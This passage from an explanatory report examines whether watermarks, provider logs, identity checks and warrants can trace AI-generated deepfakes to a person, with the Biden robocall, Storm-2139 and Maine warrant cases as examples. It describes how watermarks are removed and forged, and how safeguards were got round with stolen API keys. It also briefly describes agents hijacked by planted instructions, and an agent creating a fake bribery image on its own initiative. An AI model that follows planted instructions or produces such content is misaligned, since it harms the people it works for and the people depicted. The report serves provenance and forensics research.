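These results look much better than Wu and colleagues' editor tests, in which a mark could identify customers after one editor and fail after another. The two studies used different marks, editors and tasks. Lee and Cho tested only whether a mark was present, and they accepted a false alarm on about 1% of unmarked pictures. For Gaussian Shading, 147 matching bits out of 256 counted as a detection. If a service with 100 million accounts used that rule to name a customer, about a million accounts would match any unmarked picture by chance. The edited pictures may have kept far more of their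 bits than the rule required, but we can't tell from a detection rate whether enough remained to identify an account.

Removing a watermark can also leave evidence. Cao and colleagues built a detector that looks for signs of their own attack. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines five public attacks and argues that a picture can still show signs of manipulation after its watermark has been removed. This could help the councillor discredit the picture, but it wouldn't recover the account number.

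### Speech loses the message first

A particular weakness of speech marks is the *neural codec*, which compresses speech into a code and uses a neural network to re-create the sound. The result sounds like the original but may lack the fine detail that held the watermark. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) found no speech mark that withstood every class of processing. Neural codecs and AI denoisers were especially damaging, even though the recordings still sounded good. *NeuMark* (2026) found that AudioSeal, Meta's speech watermark, did well under ordinary signal processing but degraded severely under neural codecs. It also found that changing a recording's speed caused problems for every mark it tested.

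*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) measured detection and message recovery separately. After four passes through a neural codec, the detector found AudioSeal in 11.2% of recordings and recovered its message from 0.6%. For DeltaMark, a newer design, the figures were 89.3% and 24.6%. An investigator with such a DeltaMark recording could therefore usually learn which service made it, but would get an account number only about one time in four. Under the heaviest compression in the test, DeltaMark's detection fell to 54.6% and message recovery to 4.1%.

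Developers can train a mark to survive a particular codec, but it may not survive others. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that training with two codecs at once gave promising results on unfamiliar ones.

### What the impossibility results assume

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that a *strong* watermark is impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the content significantly worse. They assume that the attacker has

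- a way to judge whether a changed version answers the original prompt as well as the first one did
- a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over a manageable number of steps, can lead to almost any other good answer.

The attacker keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A detector that rarely raises false alarms can flag only a small share of those answers, so the result is almost certainly unmarked. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know which watermark the service uses.

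The final version only has to be as good as the original, and may mean something different. Zhang and colleagues give the example of replacing a watermarked essay with another that would get the same grade. A blackmailer can likewise use any convincing picture of the councillor taking cash.

The proof doesn't give the number of steps for a real picture or letter. It also doesn't rule out *weak* watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. Zhang and colleagues think these can still make misuse harder and help trace exact copies, but can't stop a determined attacker.

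Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on text. They changed watermarked texts step by step, up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of two originals each result had come from. The models eventually got all 4,555 cases right, so the changed texts were still far from a random selection. The best automatic judge of quality scored 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% counting only cases where people confirmed that the text had kept its quality.

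This is good evidence that the proof's step-by-step attack was slow and unreliable with the models of the time. But better models should also be better judges, as Zhang and colleagues predicted, and an attacker can use a different method. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, a single paraphrase by a small commercial model reduced detection of all seven text watermarks to chance.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on a judge of quality. Suppose the mark is a secret string of bits and damage affects each bit independently. Once half of the bits have changed, the string looks like a series of coin tosses, so a detector that accepted it would also have to accept random content. If each symbol can take q values instead of two, the limit is

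largest share of symbols that can change = 1 − 1/q

which gives 50% for bits and 75% for symbols with four values. They also showed that some codes work almost up to this limit.

Routine cropping and resizing was enough to reach this limit in practice. It flipped about half of the bits in PRC, a cryptographic mark in the starting noise, and erased the mark while the picture still looked intact. A user number fails well before this limit, when about a fifth of the bits are flipped in the earlier example of a 100-bit mark and a billion customers. The proof covers marks that consist of a hidden code, and Francati and colleagues suggest that future designs might do better by using the meaning of the content.

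### How a mark gets onto the wrong content

A forger can copy a service's mark without the service's secret key. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes two ways of copying a mark from a genuine picture. The forger can slightly alter an existing photograph so that it carries the mark, or generate a new picture that already contains it. According to *MetaSeal* (2025), a forger can also estimate the hidden signal from marked content and add it to other content.

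Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, measured how often a forger can copy two marks in the starting noise, PRC and a successor to Gaussian Shading. When there was no defence and the forger had the same image model as the service, the detectors accepted 92% to 97% of newly generated forgeries and 98% to 100% of photographs carrying a copied mark. When the forger had a different model, they still accepted 69% to 87% of the newly generated forgeries.

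The forger in these tests needed only one marked picture. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) also found that a single leaked picture was enough to make forgeries that detectors confidently accepted. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) showed that one picture was also enough to forge marks that a service adds to finished pictures, even when the forger didn't know how the watermark worked. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) did the same for autoregressive image generators and showed that a forger can make authentic photographs pass as generated.

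A service can defend against forgery by picking one of several secret keys at random for each request. A forger who combines many samples is then likely to trigger more than one key, which *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* treats as evidence of manipulation. But Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't help against a forger who copies a single picture, because that picture contains only one key.

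### Why a user number makes forgery worse

A forged zero-bit mark falsely implicates a company, which can use its lawyers, engineers and records to defend itself, whereas a forged user number implicates a customer, who may have none of these. Suppose a teacher generates a picture of a birthday cake and posts it online. If a forger copies the picture's mark onto a fake photograph of a councillor, the service's decoder will return the teacher's number, even though the teacher only shared the cake picture.

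A close match does not rule out a copied or forged mark. The 0.045% limit calculated for 64-bit codes covers only accidental matches, and a copied mark can match in all 64 places because it is the teacher's real mark. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) explain in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that the usual guarantee against false alarms, called *soundness*, covers only content made independently of the secret key. It does not cover forgeries by someone who has seen marked content.

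If anyone could have copied the mark, the customer who requested the councillor's picture can claim that somebody framed them, and the mark alone can't disprove that.

### Checking the mark against the log

A request identifier can be copied as easily as a user number, but it leads to one particular request, so the service can check what it actually produced. The procedure would work like this:

1. The service hides a request identifier in each picture and logs it with the account, along with the picture or a fingerprint of it.
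2. When an investigator submits a suspect picture, the service decodes the identifier and looks it up.
3. If there is no entry, the service names nobody.
4. If there is an entry, the service compares the suspect picture with the stored picture or fingerprint.
5. It names the account only if the two match. Otherwise it reports that someone has probably copied the mark.

In the teacher's case, the log shows a picture of a birthday cake, which clears the teacher. The check may also provide a new lead, because the forger must have had access to the cake picture. If the teacher sent it to only three people, there are few people to investigate.

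The comparison can tolerate many more differences than a search of the whole log. With the 64-bit perceptual hash described earlier, two random fingerprints differ in 16 bits or fewer about once in 26,000 comparisons. A search of ten billion stored pictures with that threshold would return nearly 400,000 accidental matches. But the identifier has already selected one entry, so the service can allow for heavy damage with little risk of an accidental match. Somebody should still compare the two pictures by eye.

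### Putting a description of the picture into the mark

Wang and colleagues designed a mark, Tripwire-WM, that doesn't need a stored picture. The service first generates a draft and summarises its content in 128 bits. It then generates the final picture from starting noise that contains this summary and a serial number. The noise is a list of 16,384 positive and negative numbers. Their signs carry the serial number and their sizes carry the summary, protected by an error-correcting code. To write one bit, the service either leaves a size a unchanged or replaces it with

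Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

where F(a) is the share of sizes that are normally smaller than a. This swaps small sizes for large ones: 0.13, which is larger than only 10% of sizes, becomes 1.64, which is larger than 90%. The sizes as a whole keep their usual distribution, so nobody without the key can see that the noise carries a message.

A mark copied from one picture to another still carries a summary of the first picture. The detector compares that summary with the picture it is checking and reports a forgery if they don't match. In tests on everyday scenes, with a forger who had the service's own model, the detector accepted fewer than 2% of newly generated forgeries and none of the photographs with copied marks. It accepted at least 99% of genuine pictures. The extra draft increased the time to make a picture from three seconds to six.

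The detector did worse on the more elaborate prompts that people share online, accepting 11% to 13% of the newly generated forgeries. Forgeries passed most often when the picture resembled the source. In the tenth of cases with the most similar prompts, about a quarter passed.

The summary is also too coarse for a case like the councillor's. It distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a picture of the same scene with a different person in it passes the check. Suppose a customer illustrates a satirical article with a generated picture of a fictional politician taking an envelope of cash. A forger could make a similar picture with the councillor's face and add the customer's mark. The summary might match, but anyone comparing the forgery with the stored original would notice the different face.

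The design also requires the summarising program to stay secret. When Wang and colleagues gave the forger a copy, the detector accepted 83% of forgeries, although an additional check stopped them all. They assume that forgers can't test their work on the detector, and warn that a public detector would have to limit queries. California's requirement for a free public detection tool makes this harder. A provider could keep the program that reads identifiers private and offer the public a separate zero-bit check, which detects only whether a mark is present.

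### Forgeries that pass the log check

Somebody can change a small part of a real output. Suppose a customer generates a harmless picture of the councillor accepting a bouquet, and somebody else replaces the flowers with cash. The edited picture still carries a genuine mark and is nearly identical to the original, so comparing fingerprints would probably point to the customer. If the service still has the original picture, an investigator can see that the cash was added later. The log shows who requested the original, but not who made the fake.

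The same problem affects text. A watermark that survives light editing also survives the insertion of a threat into an otherwise harmless letter. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes a proposal to address this by putting both a robust and a fragile mark in the text. If only the robust one remains, somebody has probably changed the wording.

A person can also upload a genuine photograph of an event and ask for a trivial edit, so that the service marks the result as AI-generated. The log will match that result, so the investigator has to look at the uploaded file as well as the output to discover the trick.

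A picture requested through a hijacked account also passes, and only evidence about who was using the account can clear its owner.

### When the log has expired

Once the provider has deleted the entry linking a watermark's identifier to an account, the watermark may still show which service made the picture, but not which account requested it. The provider may not be able to tell whether an identifier without an entry is old, misread or invented, unless it has kept some record of the identifiers it issued.

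Partial deletion is the dangerous case. If a provider deletes its pictures after 30 days but keeps the table that links identifiers to accounts, it can still name the teacher but has no cake picture to show that the mark was forged. To avoid this, it should keep a fingerprint of each picture for as long as it keeps the link to the account. Ten billion 64-bit fingerprints would take up only 80 gigabytes. A fingerprint can expose a copied mark, but detecting a subtle edit may require the picture itself.

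A permanent user number has the same weakness for as long as the account exists. A forger could copy the number from a picture the customer posted years earlier, once the provider no longer has a log to disprove the match. Tripwire-WM's detector can still compare the mark with the picture without the log, because it needs only the secret keys, the summarising program and the image model. But if only the log recorded the account, the provider can no longer identify the customer.

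### Marks with a digital signature

A digital signature could let outsiders check a mark without seeing the provider's log or knowing its secret key. Signing only the account number would not prevent copying, because a forger would copy the signature along with the number. The signature also has to cover the content, but an ordinary signature would fail as soon as someone compressed the picture.

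*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) analyses a compromise for images. The service computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes the picture and should change little when someone compresses it. It signs the embedding and hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture. Anyone with the public key can then apply the rule

accept if Embed(picture) ≈ hidden embedding, and the signature on the hidden embedding is valid

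A forger has to break the signature scheme or make a different picture with nearly the same embedding. Standard signature schemes are very hard to break, so the embedding is the weak point. It has to stay nearly the same after harmless changes to a picture but change noticeably after harmful ones, even when the forger can study it. A public check requires publishing the embedding program, and Wang and colleagues' leak test shows how much that can help a forger. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* concludes from this line of work that such marks are possible in principle but not yet practical.

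For text, Lin and colleagues constructed a watermark with a mathematical guarantee. If y stands for the outputs an attacker has seen, then, except with negligible probability,

the text passes the check ⇔ it is close to a passage in some y

The checker accepts a text if and only if it is close to something the model wrote. This gives the mark *robustness*, because a lightly edited copy still passes, and *unforgeability*, because text unlike anything the model wrote doesn't. In a second version, the checker also recovers the original passage from the marked text. If somebody added a threat to a letter the model wrote, an investigator could then see the addition even if the provider had deleted its log.

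The guarantee covers only substitutions, not insertions or deletions. Length is another obstacle. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), which proposed an earlier signature-based mark, acknowledges that a whole signature takes many tokens and that an attacker can easily destroy it. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so at 0.2 bits per word it would need a letter of about 2,560 words.

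A valid signature identifies a key, which may not correspond to a customer. If the provider signs everything with one key, the signature identifies only the provider. If each account has its own key but the provider holds them all, an employee with access to the keys could sign a picture in any customer's name.

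## From the account to the person who used it

Suppose the watermark and the provider log agree on which account requested the councillor's picture. The investigator still has to find out who controls that account and whether that person was using it when the request came in.

### What connects an account to a human being

| Tie | Where it can lead | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | The email company's records, such as a recovery phone number and past logins | Anyone can open a free address under an invented name |
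| Phone number | The subscriber, if the phone company checked their identity | Prepaid cards bought with cash, or rented numbers that receive a single confirmation code |
| Payment | A customer whose identity a bank has checked | Stolen cards, gift cards, a relative's card; free accounts have no payment at all |
| Network address | An internet subscriber, and often a home or workplace | Public wifi, or a VPN, which hides the user's address behind its own |
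| Device | A particular phone or computer that police can look for and search | Several people may use it, and many device details are easy to fake |
| Identity document | A legal name and a face | Forged or borrowed documents, or a different person using the account after the check |

Payment is usually the strongest link between an ordinary account and a person, but it identifies whoever paid, who may not be the user. Email, phone and payment details also tend to date from registration or the last renewal. The service records the network address and some device details at the time of use, so these are a better guide to who was using the account.

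Even a genuine network address may not identify a single subscriber. Mobile networks often put many customers behind the same address and tell them apart by port number, a number up to 65,535 attached to each connection. If the network reserves 1,000 ports for each customer, about 64 customers can share an address. If the service logged the address and the time but not the port, the investigator has about 64 candidates.

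Careful users can hide most of these ties, but they have to do it every time. If someone forgets to switch on their VPN for one login in 100, the chance that they slip at least once in 200 logins is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Investigators want the account's whole login history, not just the entry for the request. The history helps much less when someone opens a new account to make a single picture.

### Which services ask for identity documents

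Unlike Chinese providers of synthetic media, which must verify every user, the large American services check only some.

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring identity documents from developers who wanted its advanced models through the API, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report from June 2026. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires an original government document, a device that can photograph it and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital identity cards. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open a series of accounts with the same passport. For some products, OpenAI requires checks on the business as well as, or instead of, the person.

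ChatGPT users can normally sign up without an identity document, though OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for one. Since January 2026, OpenAI has also used software to estimate whether a user is under 18. Wallstreetcn reports that users must provide a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on where they live, to lift the resulting restrictions. A selfie alone may satisfy an age check without giving OpenAI the user's name.

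The strictest checks apply to hacking. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security researchers access to models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and the kind of customer screening that banks use. Since October 1, 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy to another device. The lower of the programme's two levels, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has the higher level, Daybreak Red. Organisations follow a separate process, in which OpenAI may check the company instead of each employee.

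Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks cover "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities, but doesn't list them. The user photographs a physical document and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system. A privacy policy that took effect on July 8 also covers identity checks in appeals. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, this applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. An investigator might well care about these accounts, but a user with something to hide can abandon the account instead of providing identification.

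A document check shows that somebody presented an acceptable document on a particular day. That person could then sell the account. A hardware key makes this harder because a buyer would need the key as well as the password, but the owner can still hand over both. Checking an organisation may also reveal little about the people in it. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's API check verified organisations, not their individual users.

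### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's, telling them to save their vote for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, counts 9,581 calls. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, who had nothing to do with the calls.

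There were two separate ways to trace the recording, one of which was to analyze its sound. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed noise and silence from the clip and scored it in 155 quarter-second segments. It then compared traces in the speech with samples from 122 speech generators. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, or from a system with similar components.

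An investigator who trusted the first result from ElevenLabs's own detector would have wrongly ruled out the company. The detector gave the phone recording a 2% likelihood of being synthetic or made with ElevenLabs, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*. It gave 84% for the version that Pindrop had cleaned.

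ElevenLabs then traced the recording to an account, which it suspended, according to a single anonymous source in the same article. The company wouldn't comment on the case and has not explained how it found the account. An obvious method would have been to transcribe the recording and search the logs for that text. Customers needed a credit card to clone a voice, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether ElevenLabs gave the card details to the authorities.

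The other trail ran through the telephone network. An industry group traces illegal calls by asking each phone company where it got them. It identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had put some of the calls onto the network, and Lingo named Life Corp. as its source. Life answered a subpoena on February 7. The calls had come through a related business, Voice Broadcasting, whose client was a political consultant named Steve Kramer.

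The public learned Kramer's name 16 days later, when NBC News published an interview with Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician. Carpenter said Kramer had hired him to make the recording. He showed reporters a text message about the script and a $150 payment from an account in the name of Kramer's father, according to Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). Kramer confirmed the story within days. The FCC later obtained emails showing that Kramer had sent the script at 8:57 a.m. on January 20 and that Carpenter had returned two versions of the audio by 10:13 a.m.

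| Finding | What established it |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs's software made the voice | Pindrop's analysis, then Carpenter's account |
| A particular ElevenLabs account requested it | ElevenLabs's search, according to one anonymous source |
| Carpenter made the recording | Carpenter's interview, then emails |
| Kramer ordered the calls | Telephone company records |
| Kramer ordered and paid for the recording | Carpenter's messages and payment records, Kramer's confession, then emails |

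Tracing the audio to an account could at best have identified Carpenter, who said he thought Kramer worked for the Biden campaign. Linking Carpenter to Kramer required their messages, the payment or a confession. There is also no public evidence that the account search helped the authorities. The FCC cites Pindrop and NBC News, not ElevenLabs's records, for the claim that Carpenter used the company's service.

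The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID, so the regulator didn't have to prove which AI service made the voice. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers' identities against independent records, Telecompetitor reported.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, even though he admitted arranging the calls (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. It also argued that the recording didn't impersonate a candidate, because it never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there.

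Kramer told reporters he would not pay the FCC. In November 2025 a federal court awarded $22,500 in a civil case that Kramer had not defended, and he refused to pay that too, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

### When the log names the victim of a theft

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was generating prohibited images with its customers' API keys. An API key is a kind of password that a customer's software sends with every request. Microsoft's keys have 52 random characters, so they are practically impossible to guess, but anyone who obtains one can make requests in the customer's name. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run software that searches for them.

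Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of stealing keys from several American companies and building a service around them. By Microsoft's account, the service worked like this:

1. A user typed a prompt into a program called de3u on their own computer.
2. The program sent the prompt to a relay server run by the group.
3. The relay passed the request to Microsoft with a stolen key, using a connection through another company's network.
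4. Microsoft's service generated the picture and attached metadata naming Microsoft's service.
5. The relay saved the picture on a rented server in Virginia and sent the result to the user. The group's software could also strip out the original metadata and insert its own.

Microsoft's log for such a request would lead to the company whose key the group had stolen, and the network address would lead towards the relay. Neither identifies the user. The relay also logged events and prompts, so an investigator who seized it might get further.

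Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members speculated about one another's names after the court papers became public in January, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In one forum post, someone claimed that a developer had leaked their own name on code-sharing sites. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile.

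By February 2025 Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, among those it accuses of building or running the tools. The complaint identifies the four users it accuses of generating intimate images of celebrities only by aliases. One email to the lawyers claimed that a single relay had over 3,500 users. Microsoft's accusations are allegations, not findings by a court.

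A customer whose account or key was stolen needs to show that someone else used it. Signs of theft include a key exposed in published code and requests that come from an unfamiliar network, arrive at odd hours, or differ from anything the customer had made before. A guilty customer could fake some of these signs by using a VPN and then reporting a break-in, so records from before the request are more convincing than a complaint made after the police get in touch.

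### Apps built on another company's model

Even when nothing has been stolen, the model provider may not know who the user is. Suppose the councillor's picture came from a greetings-card app that sends its customers' prompts to Microsoft. In February 2025 Microsoft said its Azure OpenAI Service stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, separated by customer resource (the business customer's own installation of the service). For some approved customers it stored none. Microsoft's terms make the business customer responsible for what its users do.

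The app maker might try to find the user in its own log by matching the time of the request. If its customers generate 100 pictures a minute and both companies' clocks agree to the second, only one or two requests will fit. If the clocks could be 30 seconds apart in either direction, about 100 will fit. Both companies can avoid this problem by storing the same identifier for each request.

An app maker can also send the provider a random number for each of its users. The provider then knows which requests came from the same person and can ask the app maker to block that person, without learning a name. This relies on the app maker to assign the numbers honestly and keep the list. For apps that don't ask users to register, even a perfect match yields only a network address and some device details. There may also be other companies in between, each with its own log and deletion schedule.

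Providers can respond by restricting what they offer through third-party platforms. Botcrawl reported in April 2026 that OpenAI might limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models on these platforms, where it can see less directly who is asking and why.

### Several people, one account

The account might belong to a rival candidate's campaign office, where five people share a password. The registration details and payment card would lead to the office manager, and the shared internet connection would not distinguish among the five. Device records may narrow the request down to one laptop, and the rest of the conversation may help identify the user, for instance if they also asked for a cover letter in their own name. If the laptop sits on a shared desk, the investigator may still have to find out who was using it at the time.

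Separate logins prevent much of this confusion. Business software can identify itself to Microsoft with either an API key or a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing logins. A key shared by a whole department shows only that someone with the key made the request. A token can be tied to one employee's login if the business set the software up that way, but often it identifies only the software.

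### Requests that no person typed

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and makes its own requests to models and other services. Suppose a campaign worker tells an agent to "make the councillor's record on corruption go viral". The agent writes some posts, decides they need a picture, and asks an image service for one of a councillor taking an envelope of cash. The image service's log then contains a prompt that no human wrote and that perhaps no human saw.

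Even if the account is correct and the worker is its only user, that doesn't show how much of the picture was the worker's idea. To find out, an investigator needs records of the original instruction, the agent's intermediate steps, and any approval the worker gave. The company running the agent may have these records, while the image service may have none of them. Each request would need to include an identifier for the task that produced it so that the investigator could trace it back to the instruction.

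An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The request then comes from the right account, device and network, although the account holder never wanted the picture. Unlike a stolen key, this leaves no unfamiliar login to find. The evidence is in the material the agent read, which the operator may not have kept.

Several agents often work on one document, and the finished text may be all that survives. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a watermark for this situation. Each agent has its own secret key, which slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text and computes how closely, on average, the words in the window match each agent's key. The auditor marks a boundary wherever the gap between the best and second-best match changes sharply,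 then assigns each stretch of text to the agent whose key matches it best.

The method could show that a research agent wrote the harmless background in a letter and a different agent wrote the threat. But it depends on every agent applying its mark honestly and on a trusted registry of keys, so it suits a company auditing its own system better than police pursuing a blackmailer. It also identifies only the agent, so somebody still has to find out who gave that agent its instructions.

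## Who may obtain the records, and the cost to privacy

Investigators who know which company holds a record still need the legal power to demand it. The records that could link the councillor's picture to a person are in the same databases as those of hundreds of millions of uninvolved people, so the rules on searching these databases affect far more people than the few the police want to find.

### The Maine warrant

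In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. heise's *Precedent*, a German news report based on the Forbes story, gives this sequence:

1. Since 2019, agents from Homeland Security Investigations had been looking for someone who helped run at least 15 dark web forums, where users shared child sexual abuse material, among other things. The forums had at least 300,000 users and ran on Tor, a network that hides people's addresses.
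2. An undercover agent chatted with the suspect, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Another had produced verses in the style of Donald Trump about the song Y.M.C.A.
3. The agents obtained a warrant in Maine that ordered OpenAI to hand over the user's other conversations, along with names, addresses and payment data for the account.
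4. OpenAI sent back an Excel spreadsheet. Its contents are not public.

heise's headline says the agency identified the suspect with ChatGPT data, but the article says the agents didn't need it. The suspect had told the undercover agent about medical examinations, seven years of living in Germany, and a father who had served in Afghanistan. These details led to a 36-year-old who had worked at Ramstein Air Base and applied for a job at the Pentagon. The case shows that a provider will answer such a warrant, but not that the answer can solve a case.

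Neither prompt was related to the crime, and the agents used the text only to identify the account. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, a Stanford blog post that suggested the name "reverse prompt warrant", Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly narrow. It covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers, and the agents had good reason to connect that user with the forums. By contrast, a search for everyone who had googled a particular street address might find an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

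Pfefferkorn also concludes that if OpenAI can find the one account that entered a particular prompt, it can probably also list every account that entered a given prompt. OpenAI's search of its recent logs in the copyright case supports this conclusion.

### Contents and other records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 controls how US authorities get records from companies that carry or store communications. It separates *contents*, meaning the substance of a communication, from other records about the customer. For the councillor's picture, the contents would be the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the picture itself. The account holder's name, email address and payment details are non-content records.

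The police can get non-content records more easily than contents. OpenAI gives US authorities non-content records in response to a subpoena, which an agency or prosecutor can often issue without asking a judge. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for contents. Microsoft makes the same distinction. To get a warrant, the police have to show a judge *probable cause*, a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime, and describe specifically what they want.

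Congress passed the Act long before chatbots existed, and it doesn't mention prompts. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it covers them anyway:

- A prompt is a communication even though no human receives it. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, with only a computer at the other end.
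- A prompt is also contents. Courts have disagreed about what counts as contents online, but search queries and information typed into web forms have qualified.
- The model's answer is contents too, because it conveys the substance of the exchange.
- AI companies fall into at least one of the two kinds of service that the Act regulates, so the police need a warrant for both prompts and answers.

The agents in Maine may have shared this view, since their affidavit cited the Act's sections on contents as well as those on other records. Pfefferkorn warns that an agent might have copied the citations from an old application for somebody's emails. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. However, xAI's policy requires only "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which doesn't commit xAI to insisting on a warrant.

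The Act might also block some traces altogether. Pfefferkorn cites the law professor Paul Ohm, who argues that the Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches, even with a warrant.

A request identifier is hard to place in this scheme. If an investigator reads the identifier from the councillor's picture and asks only for the name on the matching account, that looks like a request for non-content records, so a subpoena might be enough. But because the investigator already has the picture, the name would reveal who requested it. The police would need a warrant to learn the same thing by searching prompts, so a provider that wants to protect users equally in both cases would have to demand a warrant for identifier lookups too.

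### What the Supreme Court decided about location data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a search normally requires a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as the cheques they deposit and the phone numbers they dial. If this *third-party doctrine* applied to prompts, the Constitution wouldn't require a warrant to obtain them.

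On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to find the phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. About every two minutes, Google recorded the location of users who had turned on a feature called Location History. It gave the police data on 19 unnamed users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

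The court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. The majority said it made no difference that the data covered only two hours or that Google stored it. They reasoned that location records reveal a great deal. They also said that users had not shared the records in the normal sense of wanting somebody else to see them, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

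The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause at each of its three stages. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled the second and third stages unconstitutional, because the police rather than a judge chose which users to investigate further. The police had first asked for the extra data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. The court also left open whether prosecutors could still use the evidence if the warrant was invalid.

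### Extending the decision to prompts

Defence lawyers want courts to apply the same reasoning to chatbots. *Chatrie v. United States*, advice from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argues that prompts are not materially different from search queries, and that both reveal a person's private life. The majority also compared location records to emails, documents and photographs that a company stores for its users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the decision to protect data collected by many other apps.

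Prosecutors can draw on Justice Alito's dissent, in which he argued that Chatrie had volunteered his location to a company that used it for its own business. This reasoning is arguably stronger for prompts, since a phone's location is recorded in the background, while a chatbot user deliberately types and sends each request. State courts have split over search queries. NACDL notes that Colorado's supreme court considers Google searches private and Pennsylvania's does not. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis for North Carolina lawyers, says that prosecutors might still invoke the third-party doctrine for search terms, but that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information.

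The defence seems to have the better argument. A chatbot user wants software to process the prompt but doesn't usually want another person to read it, which fits the majority's description of information that people haven't truly shared. But accepting this argument would change little at a provider that already demands a warrant. For reverse prompt warrants, how specific the warrant must be matters more, and the court didn't answer that.

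The police could use three kinds of warrant to trace the councillor's picture:

| What the police give the service | What the service has to search | Accounts it might find |
|---|---|---|
| A request identifier read from the picture | One entry in a table | One |
| The picture alone | Fingerprints of every stored picture | A shortlist |
| The councillor's name and the word "bribe" | Everybody's prompts | A hundred or more |

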